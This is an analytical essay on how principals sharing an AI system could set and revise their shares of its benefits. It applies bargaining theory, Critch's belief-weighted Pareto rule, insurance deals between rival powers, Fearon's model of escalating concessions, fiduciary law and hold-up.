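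The terms depend partly on past shifts in power. If A's share has risen to 60 and its fallback then unexpectedly drops back to 20, A keeps the 60. B still does better inside the bargain than outside, so the terms don't have to change again. Avinash Dixit, Gene Grossman and Faruk Gul found a similar pattern in a model of two political parties whose power fluctuates. As Ligon and colleagues summarise it, a party's share reflects its historical support as well as its current standing.

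A penalty for leaving reduces the adjustment needed to keep A in the bargain. After the strong shift, leaving is worth 600 to A and staying at 50/50 is worth 500. With an exit penalty of 50, A would need only 55 per period to stay, and a penalty of 100 would preserve the old terms. Either penalty works only if A cannot avoid it by leaving.

### Bargaining in stages

Principals may also negotiate repeatedly because the AI improves and gives them more to divide. The proportional solution, which Kalai (1977) studied in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, handles this well. It keeps the parties' gains over their fallbacks in a fixed ratio, such as one to one. Kalai showed that parties using this rule can negotiate step by step. They can bargain over some of the possibilities first, then treat that agreement as the fallback in talks about the rest, and end up where a single negotiation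 would have put them.

Nash's rule can fail this test when the parties cannot transfer benefits one for one. Suppose A and B have fallbacks of 20 each and start with an early version of the AI that suits A better. A could gain at most 24 from it, and each point B gains reduces A's gain by two. Nash's rule gives A a gain of 12 and B a gain of 6. The finished version yields the usual surplus of 60, which they can divide freely. If they treat the first deal as their new fallback, they split the remaining 42 equally, and A ends up with 53 and B with 47. If they had waited and negotiated only once, each would have ended up with 50.

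Under a rule of equal gains, each principal gains 8 from the early version and 22 more from the finished one, so the result is 50/50 either way. Neither principal can improve its position by choosing what to discuss first. This would help a project whose capabilities arrive in stages, because the principals could begin with a modest agreement without worrying that it would tilt the next one.

However, the property assumes that the earlier agreement stays in force if later talks fail, so it doesn't protect a bargain from a change in outside power. If A can instead fall back on an AI of its own, equal gains give 60/40 after the mild shift and 75/25 after the strong one, the same splits as Nash's rule. The proportional solution is also not the only rule that passes every version of the test. *Step-by-step negotiations and utilitarianism* shows that a weaker step-by-step condition, combined with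 some standard requirements, admits two rules. One is equal gains, and the other maximises the total while leaving nobody below its fallback.

### Binmore on deals that anyone can reopen

Binmore (2006), in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, offers a more general argument for proportional gains. It starts from the philosopher John Rawls's original position, an imaginary negotiation in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing what place they will have in it. Rawls used it to argue for giving priority to the worst-off, and the economist John Harsanyi used it to defend utilitarianism, which favours the largest total. Binmore thinks people will choose utilitarian terms if some outside agency holds them to the deal, and egalitarian terms if nothing does. By egalitarian he means that gains over the status quo are in fixed proportion, as in Kalai's rule.

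In *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy. The Case of Ken Binmore*, Ślepowroński (2025) retells an example of Binmore's that makes the difference easier to see. Adam and Eve have to choose one of ten places to meet. Failing to meet is worth 4 to Adam and 2 to Eve. Three of the places matter here.

| Place | Adam's gain over not meeting | Eve's gain | Total | Rule that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
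| 6 | 24 | 24 | 48 | Egalitarian |
| 7 | 30 | 20 | 50 | Nash |
| 8 | 36 | 16 | 52 | Utilitarian |

If a unit of gain counts equally whoever receives it, and each negotiator is equally likely to turn out to be Adam or Eve, place 8 offers an average gain of 26 and place 6 offers 24. Negotiators who are bound by the result therefore choose place 8. But if either can demand a new draw of the roles, that deal does not last, because whoever turns out to be Eve has gained 16 and can expect 26 from another draw. At place 6, neither would gain by drawing again.

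If the same holds for a shared AI, principals who can always reopen the terms will have trouble sustaining a target that produces the largest total at one principal's expense. They could accept such a target if they could bind themselves to it. The choice between the largest total and equal gains matters only when the principals cannot compensate each other, as when they must decide which country's laws the AI follows. If they can divide the benefit freely, as A and B can, they can choose the most productive target and still gain equally.

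The argument is weakest in moving from the imaginary negotiation to a real one, because a real principal knows which side it is on. When A reopens the terms after its fallback has risen, it is using its new strength and has no interest in a draw that might turn it into B. Face-to-face bargaining of this kind leads to Nash's solution, which is place 7 in the example. Binmore's conclusion therefore requires the principals to reason as if they might have been each other. He believes evolution gave people this habit through food-sharing within families, whose members really didn't know who would come home hungry.

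The economist Robert Sugden doubts that the habit works this way. In a comment published with Binmore's lecture, he says that in his experience, when two drivers meet at a crossroads, the first to arrive goes first because everyone expects it. Drivers come to see breaking this convention as unfair without imagining any negotiation. Binmore agrees that conventions evolve gradually but replies that Rawls and Harsanyi had identified something real about how fairness norms work. If Sugden is right, principals might defend 50/50 simply because it is the existing arrangement, which would favour the least-change rule over any recalculation.

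Scale is another difficulty, since Binmore himself says that our sense of fairness did not evolve for the problems of nation states. Ślepowroński argues that Binmore still tries to extend it to public policy, without comparing it with other ways of solving coordination problems. He concludes that the evolutionary story, even if true, does not justify egalitarian policies and could be used against them. He would use fairness norms alongside other mechanisms without giving any one of them priority.

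Binmore's doubts about commitment are more persuasive. Harsanyi and Rawls both assumed that people would feel bound by the deal, and Binmore (1989) had already identified this as a difficulty in Harsanyi's version in *Social Contract I*. He argues that officials cannot simply enforce the deal, because they have interests of their own. A shared AI might be a better enforcer if no principal could capture it, and the principals could then sustain utilitarian terms.

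Karl Widerquist (2009), in *Review of Ken Binmore, Natural Justice*, observes that Binmore equates justice with a working social contract. On that view, a declining principal has no claim to terms that its partners would not uphold. Even the egalitarian terms offer it limited protection, because they depend on numbers for how much worth society attaches to each party. Binmore expects social evolution to adjust these numbers until the fair outcome matches Nash's. In the meeting example, Adam and Eve would both come to think it fair for Adam to gain one and a half times as much as Eve, as he does at place 7.

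## Shares that change by prior agreement

Under Petrosyan's schedule, A and B move from 50/50 to 60/40 in the second period without renegotiating, because they agreed to the move at the founding. B may dislike the new split, but it consented to it. In a renegotiation, A asks for 60 after its fallback has risen, and B has never agreed to that change.

A schedule requires the principals to know what will happen. If they don't, they can write conditional terms, such as 60/40 if A's fallback reaches 40 and 50/50 if it doesn't. They might want such terms because they disagree about the future and each expects to gain from a bet. They might also share uncertainty about the future and want to insure each other against it.

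### Weights that follow the better predictor

Critch worked out exactly how an AI's priorities have to shift when its principals disagree about the facts. Each principal starts with a weight. The AI multiplies it by the probability that this principal's beliefs gave to what the AI has since observed, so a principal who predicted well gains weight relative to one who was surprised. At each step the AI picks the action *a* that maximises

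w1 · P1(h) · E1[U1 | h, a] + w2 · P2(h) · E2[U2 | h, a]

Here *h* is the history of what the AI has observed and done, and w1 and w2 are the starting weights. P1(h) is the probability that principal 1 would have assigned to those observations at the founding, given the AI's actions. E1[U1 | h, a] is the utility that principal 1 would now expect from action *a*, based on its own beliefs. That expectation depends on the AI's later actions, so the AI's designers have to solve the last step first and work backwards.

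The proof uses an imaginary coin toss, made before the start, that picks one principal with chances w1 and w2. The chosen principal's beliefs about the world are true, and the AI should serve that principal's utility. Critch showed that a policy is efficient for the two principals exactly when it would be the best policy for an AI that cannot see how the coin landed. The shifting weights are the probabilities such an AI would assign to the two outcomes, which it would update by Bayes' rule in favour of whichever principal's beliefs had better predicted the observations.

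Critch and Russell illustrate the theorem with a cake. Alice and Bob own a robot that will either give the whole cake to one of them or cut it in half for them to share. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 percent sure the cake will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second policy, although it will leave one of them with nothing.

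The formula produces this policy from equal starting weights. When the cake turns out to be red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 13.5, against 10 for cutting it in half. No fixed weights can produce this policy. If Alice's fixed weight is between a third and two thirds, with the rest going to Bob, the robot cuts every cake in half. Outside that range, it gives every cake to the same person. At exactly a third or two thirds, two options tie, but one of the principals still cannot expect more than 20.

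If Alice and Bob disagreed only mildly, with each 60 percent sure, the bet would be worth 18 to each of them, and the formula would still have the robot cut the cake in half.

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple AI that follows the rule. It crosses a grid that represents a frozen lake, and each principal wants it to reach a different goal. Principal 1 believes that every move succeeds, while principal 2 believes that one in five fails. In the first run, every move succeeded. The AI initially headed for principal 2's goal, but each success cut principal 2's weight relative to principal 1's by a fifth. After eight successes, that relative weight had fallen to about a sixth of its starting value, and the AI turned towards principal 1's goal. In a second run, the lake was slippery and the first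 move failed. Principal 1 had considered this impossible, so its weight fell to zero, and no later observation could have restored it. Under this rule, a principal that is completely certain of something loses all its influence if the AI observes otherwise.

Desai and colleagues also estimated what the losing principal would expect from the AI as each run progressed, because a principal that expects little may be tempted to end the cooperation. In the first run, principal 2 would have remained hopeful until the AI turned, when its expectations would have dropped sharply. In the second run, principal 1's expectations would have collapsed after a single move. Neither principal could leave, so the experiment shows when the temptation would arise but not how strong it would be.

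### What the theorem leaves out

Critch's theorem covers every efficient policy, including one that serves principal 1 and ignores principal 2. It leaves out fallbacks, so A and B cannot use it to choose starting weights or to work out how much either can lose and still benefit from sharing the AI. This omission matters a great deal when A and B can divide the benefit freely and care only about average amounts, because any difference in weights then gives one side everything, and the other would do better alone. If each has a fallback of 20 points, a permanent bet can move at most 30 of either principal's 50 points before the loser has a reason to leave.

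The weights also depend on how accurate each principal's predictions were, which may have little to do with power. A rise in A's fallback changes the weights only if the principals disagreed about how likely it was. If A expected to grow and B did not expect this, the AI will favour A once A has grown, which is when A needs the shared system least.

Critch lists honest reporting as another open problem, because a principal may exaggerate how much the AI's decisions affect it. A conference reviewer of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* thought the rule would at least discourage lying about beliefs, since accurate predictions increase a principal's weight. The cake example shows that it may not. Suppose Bob reports that he is 90 percent sure the cake is green, and Alice is really 60 percent sure it is red. If she reports this honestly, the robot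 will give her the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green, so she expects 0.6 × 30 = 18. If she claims to be only 50 percent sure, she still gets all of a red cake, but her weight after a green one is just high enough for the robot to split it, so she expects 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 20 = 26. She has to know what Bob will report to work this out.

Another reviewer doubted that principals would be willing or able to state their beliefs precisely enough, and thought people often prefer a fair deal to a more efficient one that favours the other side. Critch worries about evidence that only one side has seen. If Bob knows something about cakes that Alice doesn't, she should want to learn it before betting against him, and she might give up some weight in exchange for it. The theorem applies only after such trades, when the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree.

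Critch and Russell assume that the principals choose a policy once and then have nothing more to do. They leave for later work the case in which the principals keep some control over the AI, and this is the most serious omission for a bargain between states or companies. They also acknowledge that these bets make a contract more attractive only if the principals will still uphold it after one of them has lost.

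### Insurance between rivals

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers deals that do not depend on the two sides disagreeing about the odds. Suppose the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take nearly all future resources. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser 1. Each power has logarithmic utility, so multiplying its units by ten always adds the same amount of utility. In base 10, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An equal split would guarantee each power 5,000 units.

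At other odds, a power with probability *p* of winning values the gamble at 10^(4*p*) units. It will accept an even split if that value is below 5,000, meaning *p* is below about 0.92. The same is true of its rival, so both will accept an even split when *p* is between about 0.08 and 0.92. Outside that range, they can still find a deal that both prefer to the gamble, but it has to favour the power more likely to win.

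| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least its rival would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

The surplus tends to shrink as the powers learn who is likely to win, because a power that is certain to win has nothing left to insure against. If they start at even odds and new evidence will make one of them a 90 percent favourite, the surplus will fall from 9,800 to 6,016 whichever power that is. Waiting lowers the expected surplus even when the evidence might bring the odds closer to even. With the leader at 80 percent, the surplus is about 8,400. If next year's evidence is equally likely to put the leader at 70 or 90 percent, the surplus would rise to about 9,350 in the first case and fall to 6,016 in the second, for an average of about 7,700. The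 average is lower than today's surplus because the surplus falls faster the further the odds are from even.

A leader might still want to wait, because it would gain by waiting if the two sides always split the surplus equally. Forethought argues that the leader's rival can offer it a larger share of today's surplus to settle now, which leaves both better off than waiting. By the same logic, a deal that expires early loses much of the gain from settling now, because the next terms will depend on who is ahead by then.

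News can destroy insurance, a point that Denderski and Stoltenberg (2015), in *On Positive Value of Information in Risk Sharing*, trace to Jack Hirshleifer's work in 1971. They add that when enforcement is limited, public information also helps by reducing the problems that private information causes. If rival AI powers each suspect the other of knowing more about its own chances, joint testing of each other's systems might therefore shrink the surplus from a deal but still help them reach one. *The Two Faces of Information* identifies a different benefit, that people who know more can prepare better on their own.

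Forethought's figures depend heavily on the utility function. A power that valued every unit equally would value the gamble at 5,000.5 units and would have no reason to share. The figures also depend on how much the loser keeps. If the loser kept 100 units instead of 1, the gamble would be worth 1,000 at even odds. The calculation leaves out the costs and dangers of the race itself, and including them would make sharing more attractive. The assumption that the winner will share as agreed is harder to justify, and Forethought is only tentatively hopeful about the untested devices that might ensure this.

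Readers of the forum version of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* disagreed about what the two powers should do with their uncertainty. One proposed that they build a single AI together, which could also solve the enforcement problem. Another preferred that they agree not to build such a system until there is broad consensus on how to make it safe. A LessWrong commenter on the essay questioned whether the deal has to come first. Some winners might compensate the loser afterwards, for example because they treat their own choice as evidence of how others in their position would choose. A principal that expects to lose would be unwise to count on this.

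### Consent before the outcome and regret after it

Once the result is known, one side will usually wish it had refused. In a bet, this is the side that predicted badly. In the power-sharing deal, it is the winner, which must give up half of the 10,000 units it could have had and is also the side strong enough to act on its complaint.

Forethought distinguishes regretting an outcome from discovering that the original reasoning was flawed. Only the second is a plausible reason to cancel a deal. Nobody could buy insurance if consent lapsed whenever the result was disappointing. Alice cannot fairly complain that the cake was green, because she accepted that risk in return for the chance of a whole cake. The winner of the race cannot fairly complain either, because it would have welcomed its rival's promise if it had lost.

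Some economists think that consent to a bet should count for less than consent to insurance. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, compare two people who swap an apple for a banana with two who bet on the price of oil. The swap reflects different tastes, which cannot be mistaken, but the gamblers disagree about the odds and cannot both be right. They therefore count a deal as an improvement only if everyone involved prefers it and would still prefer it under some single shared belief. The cake bet fails this test because Alice gains from it only if the probability of red is above two thirds, and Bob only if it is below one third. The even split between rival powers passes, because any probability between about 0.08 and 0.92 would justify it to both. Agreement that rests on clashing beliefs is usually called "spurious unanimity", and *Reservation of Judgment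 and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) identifies it as the source of a family of impossibility theorems about combining people's preferences.

Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2013), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, consider a stricter standard of good faith, under which each party must also believe that the deal is good for the others. Suppose the leader thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning, while its rival privately puts the leader's chance at 95 percent. Both will accept an even split, and a shared belief in 80 percent would justify it. But the rival thinks the leader is making a mistake by accepting, since at 95 percent the gamble would be worth 6,310 units to the leader.

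These tests are better for deciding which deals to make than which to honour. Alice bet knowing that Bob disagreed with her, so she still owes him the green cake. The leader has a better case for backing out if its rival was hiding evidence, because it agreed to the split without knowing something that its rival knew.

Parties can insure each other against an outcome because they don't yet know it, but not understanding what they are giving up undermines their consent. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, and they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums. Courts can already cancel contracts for duress, mistake or gross unfairness, though poor judgement alone is rarely enough. Forethought suggests that the parties could go further by letting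 an agreed future AI model cancel a deal that was ill-conceived when they made it, or by capping the fraction of future resources that anyone can stake, perhaps at 10 percent. The cap is easier to apply, because any later judge will know how the deal turned out, and a bad result tends to make the original reasoning look worse than it was.

A bet that one side can influence raises a different complaint. If Alice dyes the cake red, Bob's loss is more than bad luck, because he agreed to odds that assumed nobody would interfere. He would have less to complain about if he had known about the dye and asked for better terms. Critch's formula accounts for the AI's actions but has no term for the principals' actions, so a principal with access to the AI's sensors could make its own predictions come true.

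Equal power-sharing gives a power less reason to use the shared AI to strengthen its position, because improving its chance of winning gains it nothing as long as the split holds. The incentive is stronger when the terms reward growth. If A and B agree to move from 50/50 to 60/40 once A's fallback reaches 40, A gains 10 points per period by reaching that level and might use the shared AI to get there. B agreed to the threshold but may not have agreed to let A use the AI to reach it.

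## Whether power gained from the shared AI should enlarge a share

A's fallback may improve for reasons unrelated to the bargain. But if A gains strength from what the shared AI gives it, the current terms help determine who is stronger at the next negotiation. A small advantage could then grow with each renegotiation, and B could help weaken its own position by supporting the shared AI.

### How one concession leads to another

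Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, modelled this problem with two states that divide territory. In each period one state proposes a division, and the other accepts it or goes to war. Each state's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held in the previous period, so giving up land now weakens it in the next. Despite this, the second state never goes to war in the model if the territory is finely divisible, neither state enjoys gambling and a small change in territory changes the odds only slightly, because the first state can then always find a demand too small to be worth fighting over.

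Suppose A and B share a project that yields 100 per period and is worth 1,000 in total. They start with a 50/50 split, and A makes the demands. Each side's chance of winning a struggle for the system equals its current share, and a struggle would cost B 200. If shares had no effect on power, A could demand 20 extra points at once, but no more after that. Because shares do affect power, B resists harder, and by Fearon's formula A can take only 2 points per period. The split after ten periods is 70/30 either way, but when shares affect power, A keeps taking points until B has none left.

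The outcome is different if power depends less strongly on territory, a condition Fearon calls "defense dominance". A state that gives up land then keeps most of its ability to fight, so its rival soon has to stop taking more, and the two reach a stable division from almost any starting point. Under "offense dominance", when a little more land makes a state much stronger, the larger state gradually absorbs the smaller one, even if the smaller state makes all the offers. But a concession may also make the state that receives it less aggressive, because that state now has more to lose from a war and less left to win (Baliga and Sjöström 2013, *Bargaining and War*).

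### When an advantage feeds on itself

An advantage can also grow when the principals recalculate their terms and split the surplus equally. The gap between their shares then equals the gap between their fallbacks. The table starts from a 52/48 split and shows three rounds of talks under two assumptions about how each principal's previous share affects its fallback.

| Round of talks | Fallback = 1.5 × last share − 45 | Fallback = 0.5 × last share + 5 |
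|---|---|---|
| Start | 52/48 | 52/48 |
| 1 | 53/47 | 51/49 |
| 2 | 54.5/45.5 | 50.5/49.5 |
| 3 | 56.75/43.25 | 50.25/49.75 |

In the middle column, shares of 52 and 48 produce fallbacks of 33 and 27, a gap of 6, so the next split is 53/47. The gap grows by half every round, and after six rounds the split is about 73/27 and B has no fallback left. In the right-hand column, the same shares produce fallbacks of 31 and 29, and the gap halves each round.

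The fallbacks add up to 60 under both formulas, so the surplus is always 40. Any advantage grows if an extra point of share adds more than one point to a principal's fallback, and fades if it adds less. Growth seems more likely when a principal can spend its share on its own AI that helps improve itself, and fading seems more likely when most of the share goes to things like pensions and hospitals.

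The advantage grows only if the principals keep recalculating. Fearon conjectures that when both sides must agree to any change, a division will last if neither would fight to overturn it. In the middle column, A would do better alone only if its share were above 90, so giving B a veto would preserve the original 52/48 split. A veto gives less protection if A can save up its benefits, because A's fallback may then keep rising while its share stays the same.

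Some concessions can't be made gradually. A might demand a full copy of the model, for example, which would make it much stronger at once. Fearon found that if A already prefers fighting to the current terms, and both sides care enough about the future, B will fight rather than accept such a jump in A's power, however small. Powell objects that this result treats the losses from a war as negligible next to a long future. If fighting permanently destroys a fraction of the benefits, he finds that only a large jump leads to a fight, with the same threshold as for other shifts in power. But this holds only if B makes the offers and so keeps what both sides save by not fighting. If A makes them, a jump of any size can still lead to a fight. Principals therefore have good reason to grant access by the hour instead of handing over copies.

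### Reasons to let shares follow power

In *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo* (1975), the economist James Buchanan gives a practical argument for adjusting the terms. People who inherit an agreement compare their position with what they could expect from new talks. If the gap is large, more of them break the rules, and the community has to spend more on enforcement or renegotiate. In his example, a strong party and a weak one would get 10 and 2 units under anarchy, and they agree on 15 and 7. If the strong party later comes to believe that anarchy would leave each party with 6, it may accept 13 and 9 to make its position more secure.

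The strong party in this example gives up more than it must to keep its partner in, since the weak one would still get only 6 by leaving. But it gives up less than it would under a new equal split of the surplus, which would be 11 each. Buchanan deliberately bases the concession on a kind of insurance rather than on justice. He expects that whoever enforces the agreement will grow reluctant to defend terms that no longer match the parties' real strength. A shared AI that enforced the terms reliably would give the strong party less reason to make the concession.

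Wanting to keep A in the project justifies only the increase that the least-change rule allows, which may be smaller than A would ask for. If a larger share greatly increases A's power, giving A more than the rule allows also makes its next demand larger.

A usually doesn't need a larger share as a reward for using its benefits well, because it already gains from what it builds. A factory built with its 50 points, for example, benefits A whether or not its share rises. A rival AI is an exception, because it may bring A little except better terms while the joint project continues. B has no obvious reason to give up some of its own share to reward that. B has more reason to reward A for an investment that improves the shared AI itself, and the reward could then come out of the increase in the total.

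### Reasons not to

The first objection to a larger share is that A's new power came from an asset that belongs to both principals. This is too broad, because the bargain gave A half of the benefits to use as it liked, and B's half came from the same asset. If B can claim whatever A makes from its half, that half never really belonged to A. The objection is much stronger when A used something the principals had not divided, such as the system's spare capacity or its private data about B.

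Another concern is that the AI would help rewrite its own mandate. Suppose its work strengthens A, and A uses that strength to obtain a target that serves A better. The AI will then strengthen A further, although neither principal chose this direction at the founding. This is a concern if the effect is large and B cannot refuse new terms, even though the principals do the rewriting and almost any useful AI will affect the balance between them.

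B can also say that it never agreed to contribute to its own decline. A might reply that B knew A could invest its share and could have asked for limits. That is a fair reply if B objects to A's growth, but B did not agree that A should later have 60 points just by letting A use its 50 freely.

### Gauthier's proviso

These arguments leave open which gains A may fairly bring to new talks. In *Morals by agreement*, the philosopher David Gauthier (1986) argues that nobody may bring to the bargaining an advantage gained by making another party worse off. He calls this rule the proviso and derives it from John Locke's condition that people who take land must leave "enough, and as good" for others. Gauthier rejects Buchanan's view that bargaining should start from whatever the parties would have without cooperation, however they came by it. He also rejects the economist John Harsanyi's view that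 it should start from the position the parties could reach by threatening each other.

*Right constraints?* (Lehning, 1990) explains the test for whether A has made B worse off, which compares B's situation with what B could have expected if A had been absent. Failing to help B does not count as making B worse off. A may also harm B if it compensates B fully, leaving B with no net loss, but A does not have to pay what B could have charged for permission.

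By this test, A can count a fallback it raised by investing its own share, because B is no worse off than it would have been without A, but not damage it did to B. Suppose that in the strong shift A's fallback rose from 20 to 60 through honest investment, while B's fell from 20 to 10 because A sabotaged B's laboratories. The proviso restores B's fallback to 20, so a fresh bargain gives 70/30 instead of 75/25.

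Lehning objects that the proviso permits unequal starting points. Each party arrives with its natural talents and whatever it has fairly acquired, and the parties never negotiate over whether those advantages should count. Gunnarsson (2009), in *From here to pre-social agreement*, likewise concludes that some people in Gauthier's initial situation have better bargaining positions than others. Lehning would prefer two agreements, one on what each party may bring to the bargain and another on how to divide the surplus. Principals founding a shared AI could do this by agreeing in advance which kinds of growth will count in later talks.

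The proviso is also rather lenient for people who are already partners. Its baseline is a world in which A does not exist, so A could take a good deal from their joint project before B became worse off than in that world. People who manage something for others have stricter legal duties.

### Private profit from a position of trust

The English rule dates to *Keech v Sandford* (1726). A trustee held the lease of a market's profits for a child. When the landlord refused to renew it for the child, the trustee took a new lease for himself. The court did not accuse him of fraud, but it held that he was "the only person of all mankind" who could not have the lease. According to Casemine's *Keech v. Sandford*, he had to transfer it to the child and account for the profits since the renewal, though the court protected him from liability under the lease's terms. If trustees could keep such leases,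 they might not try hard to renew them for the people they serve.

A New York court applied a similar duty to business partners in 1928. In *Meinhard v. Salmon*, two men divided the net profits from a twenty-year lease, and Salmon alone managed the property. He then took up a new lease without telling Meinhard about the opportunity, and the court gave Meinhard just under half of it. The court held that joint adventurers owe each other "the duty of the finest loyalty" while the enterprise continues, and that this duty forbids many things that parties dealing at arm's length may do.

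Wilde (2025), in *Causation and the fiduciary 'No Profit' rule*, explains that a fiduciary (someone trusted to act for another) must hand over an unauthorised profit even if they acted in good faith, caused no loss and earned the money through hard work. In the UK Supreme Court's *Rukhadze and others (Appellants) v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another (Respondents)* (2025), three businessmen had diverted an opportunity from the firms they served. They argued that they could have made the same profit lawfully by resigning earlier. The court rejected this argument and upheld an order to pay $134 million.

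That sum was what remained after a 25 percent deduction for the men's own work and skill. Such deductions are one limit on the rule. Another is that a fiduciary may keep a profit if the person it serves gave informed consent. Lord Leggatt, one of the judges, would define the duty more narrowly, as a ban on using property, information or opportunities that belong to the other party. Wilde criticises the court for not distinguishing between a fiduciary who could have made the profit lawfully and one who would have done so, and thinks the court left a vague test for future cases.

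The comparison fits a shared AI best when one principal runs the system for both, as Salmon ran the property. It fits less well when two governments negotiate as rivals and neither has agreed to look after the other's interests. The disputed gains in these cases were also opportunities or information, not profits the partners had already divided. The rule is therefore a poor basis for a claim on what A does with its own 50 points.

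### Four ways for A to grow

Suppose A and B receive equal benefits, but A invests its half while B spends its own, and A's fallback rises from 20 to 40. Neither the proviso nor the fiduciary rule gives B a claim to A's gains, because B had the same opportunity and enjoyed what it bought. If they negotiate new terms, A can fairly count its higher fallback. But B has done nothing that obliges it to reopen the terms, and A can keep its investments while the split stays at 50/50. B has a better complaint if it never had a real chance to invest, perhaps because 50 points would build a data centre in A's country but not in B's.

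A case is harder to judge when the AI's advice happens to suit A better, perhaps because A has chip factories that can use the AI's designs and B has none. Nobody has cheated, and under the proviso the AI has merely helped B less. But if the advice is worth 55 to A and 45 to B, the principals are not receiving the equal benefits they agreed on. A payment of 5 from A to B would correct this. Giving A a larger share because of the strength it gained would make the inequality worse, and could start the kind of growth shown in the middle column of the table.

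If A takes extra access in secret, the two tests can disagree. Suppose A runs private research on the shared system at night, when B has no use for it. B loses nothing, so on a literal reading the proviso may allow it. The fiduciary rule forbids it whether or not B loses anything. The fiduciary rule gives the better answer, since the spare capacity belonged to both principals and A hid what it was doing. In later talks, the principals should ignore the strength A gained this way, and A should hand over any profit. A cannot hand back what its researchers have learned, so its real fallback will stay better than the one assumed in the talks.

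Finally, A may grow stronger for reasons unrelated to the AI, such as an oil discovery. B has no complaint about the source of that strength, but it doesn't follow that A deserves a larger share, because the oil adds nothing to the joint AI's output. A can argue only that a new agreement would now favour it, which gives B a practical reason to concede once A would do better by leaving.

### Freezing the baseline

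The principals could avoid these judgements with a frozen baseline, a rule that later talks use the fallbacks from the founding date. A and B would always bargain from fallbacks of 20 each. If the joint AI's yield rose to 140, each would get 70, however strong A had become. Neither could improve its terms by gaining power, so an early advantage could not lead to better terms and then to more power.

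One drawback is that the rule preserves any inequality at the founding. If the project had begun with fallbacks of 40 for A and 20 for B, B's share would stay at 40 even after it caught up with A. The rule also cannot keep A in the project once A would do better alone. After the strong shift, A's fallback is 60 and B's is 10, so insisting on 50/50 would lead them to separate and lose 30 of the 100 points per period. The principals could allow an exception that gives a party that would otherwise leave just enough to stay, but A would then gain from pushing its fallback above 50. The exception still seems worthwhile, because A would have to grow a great deal before it could use it.

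A more precise rule would count unrelated growth and exclude whatever came from the shared AI. Suppose A's fallback has risen from 20 to 40, and an arbitrator finds that half of the increase came from the AI. The talks would then use fallbacks of 30 for A and 20 for B, which gives a 55/45 split. A would get 60 if it proved that none of the increase came from the AI, and 50 if B proved that all of it did, so ten points per period would depend on a question that may have no clear answer. After twenty years, the AI might have affected nearly everything in A's economy, and nobody could observe how A would have developed without it.

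Money makes the problem worse because A can choose which funds to spend on what. It could spend its AI benefits on hospitals and use the tax revenue it saves to build data centres for a rival system. Its accounts would then accurately show that no money from the shared AI had gone into that system.

Courts avoid much of this difficulty by making the fiduciary prove that a gain was not part of the improper profit. Wilde notes that often only the fiduciary knows the relevant facts. Placing the same burden of proof on A is reasonable for secret access. But if the principals applied it to all of A's growth, A could prove so little after a few decades that the rule would in practice become a frozen baseline.

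Access to the system is much easier to trace than wealth. The principals could record who used the shared AI, for how long and for what purpose, and exclude only gains from unauthorised use. This is close to Lord Leggatt's version of the duty, and it leaves each principal free to use its own share. The records would not show whether the AI's ordinary advice had favoured A. To find that out, they would have to compare what each principal had gained by following it.

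## The risk of giving up an independent AI programme

Even if A uses the shared AI as agreed, B can weaken its own position by complying with the bargain. Suppose the bargain requires B to close its own AI programme. Once B's researchers have left and it has sold its chips, it has no fallback, and A can ask for better terms. Economists call this hold-up: extracting better terms from a partner that has made an investment or sacrifice it cannot undo.

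An oil discovery in A's country weakens B's position whether or not B has signed a deal. Hold-up, by contrast, arises only because B carries out its side of the deal, so B can avoid it by refusing to sign. Much of the damage from hold-up is therefore the loss of good deals that the two sides never make.

### The printing press and the closed laboratory

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) illustrates the problem with the example of a printing press. A publisher agrees to rent the press for $5,500 a day, which just covers the owner's daily costs of $4,000 to pay it off and $1,500 to run it. Once the press is installed, the next-best customer nearby would pay only $3,500. The publisher can then claim that business is bad and cut the rent to just above $3,500. The owner would lose almost $2,000 a day by accepting,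 but would lose more by switching customers. If there were no second customer, the owner could lose up to $3,000 a day before it was worth moving the press elsewhere.

The owner can also invent breakdowns and demand more money from the publisher, because a newspaper cannot wait for a new press. A court might eventually side with the publisher, but the delay alone would be expensive, so the threat works even if courts would enforce the contract. No contract covers everything, and whoever controls the press decides what the contract leaves open.

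An independent AI programme serves the same purpose for B as the second customer. The table shows what A and B would each get from a new bargain in four situations.

| Situation | Fallbacks (A, B) | Fresh bargain (A/B) |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep their own programmes | 20, 20 | 50/50 |
| B closes its programme | 20, 0 | 60/40 |
| B closes its programme, and A could run the shared AI alone | 70, 0 | 85/15 |
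| Both close their programmes, and neither could run the shared AI alone | 0, 0 | 50/50 |

If B only closes its programme, reopening the terms would cut its share from 50 to 40, which is still twice the 20 it could get alone. B would therefore join even if it expected A to reopen the terms immediately. The third situation is worse for B because A hosts the shared AI and could get 70 from it without B. Renegotiation would then leave B with 15, less than it would get by staying out. Since A cannot commit to the 50/50 split, B refuses, and they lose a deal that would have given them 60 more in total than working separately. B would refuse whenever A could get more than 60 by running the system alone.

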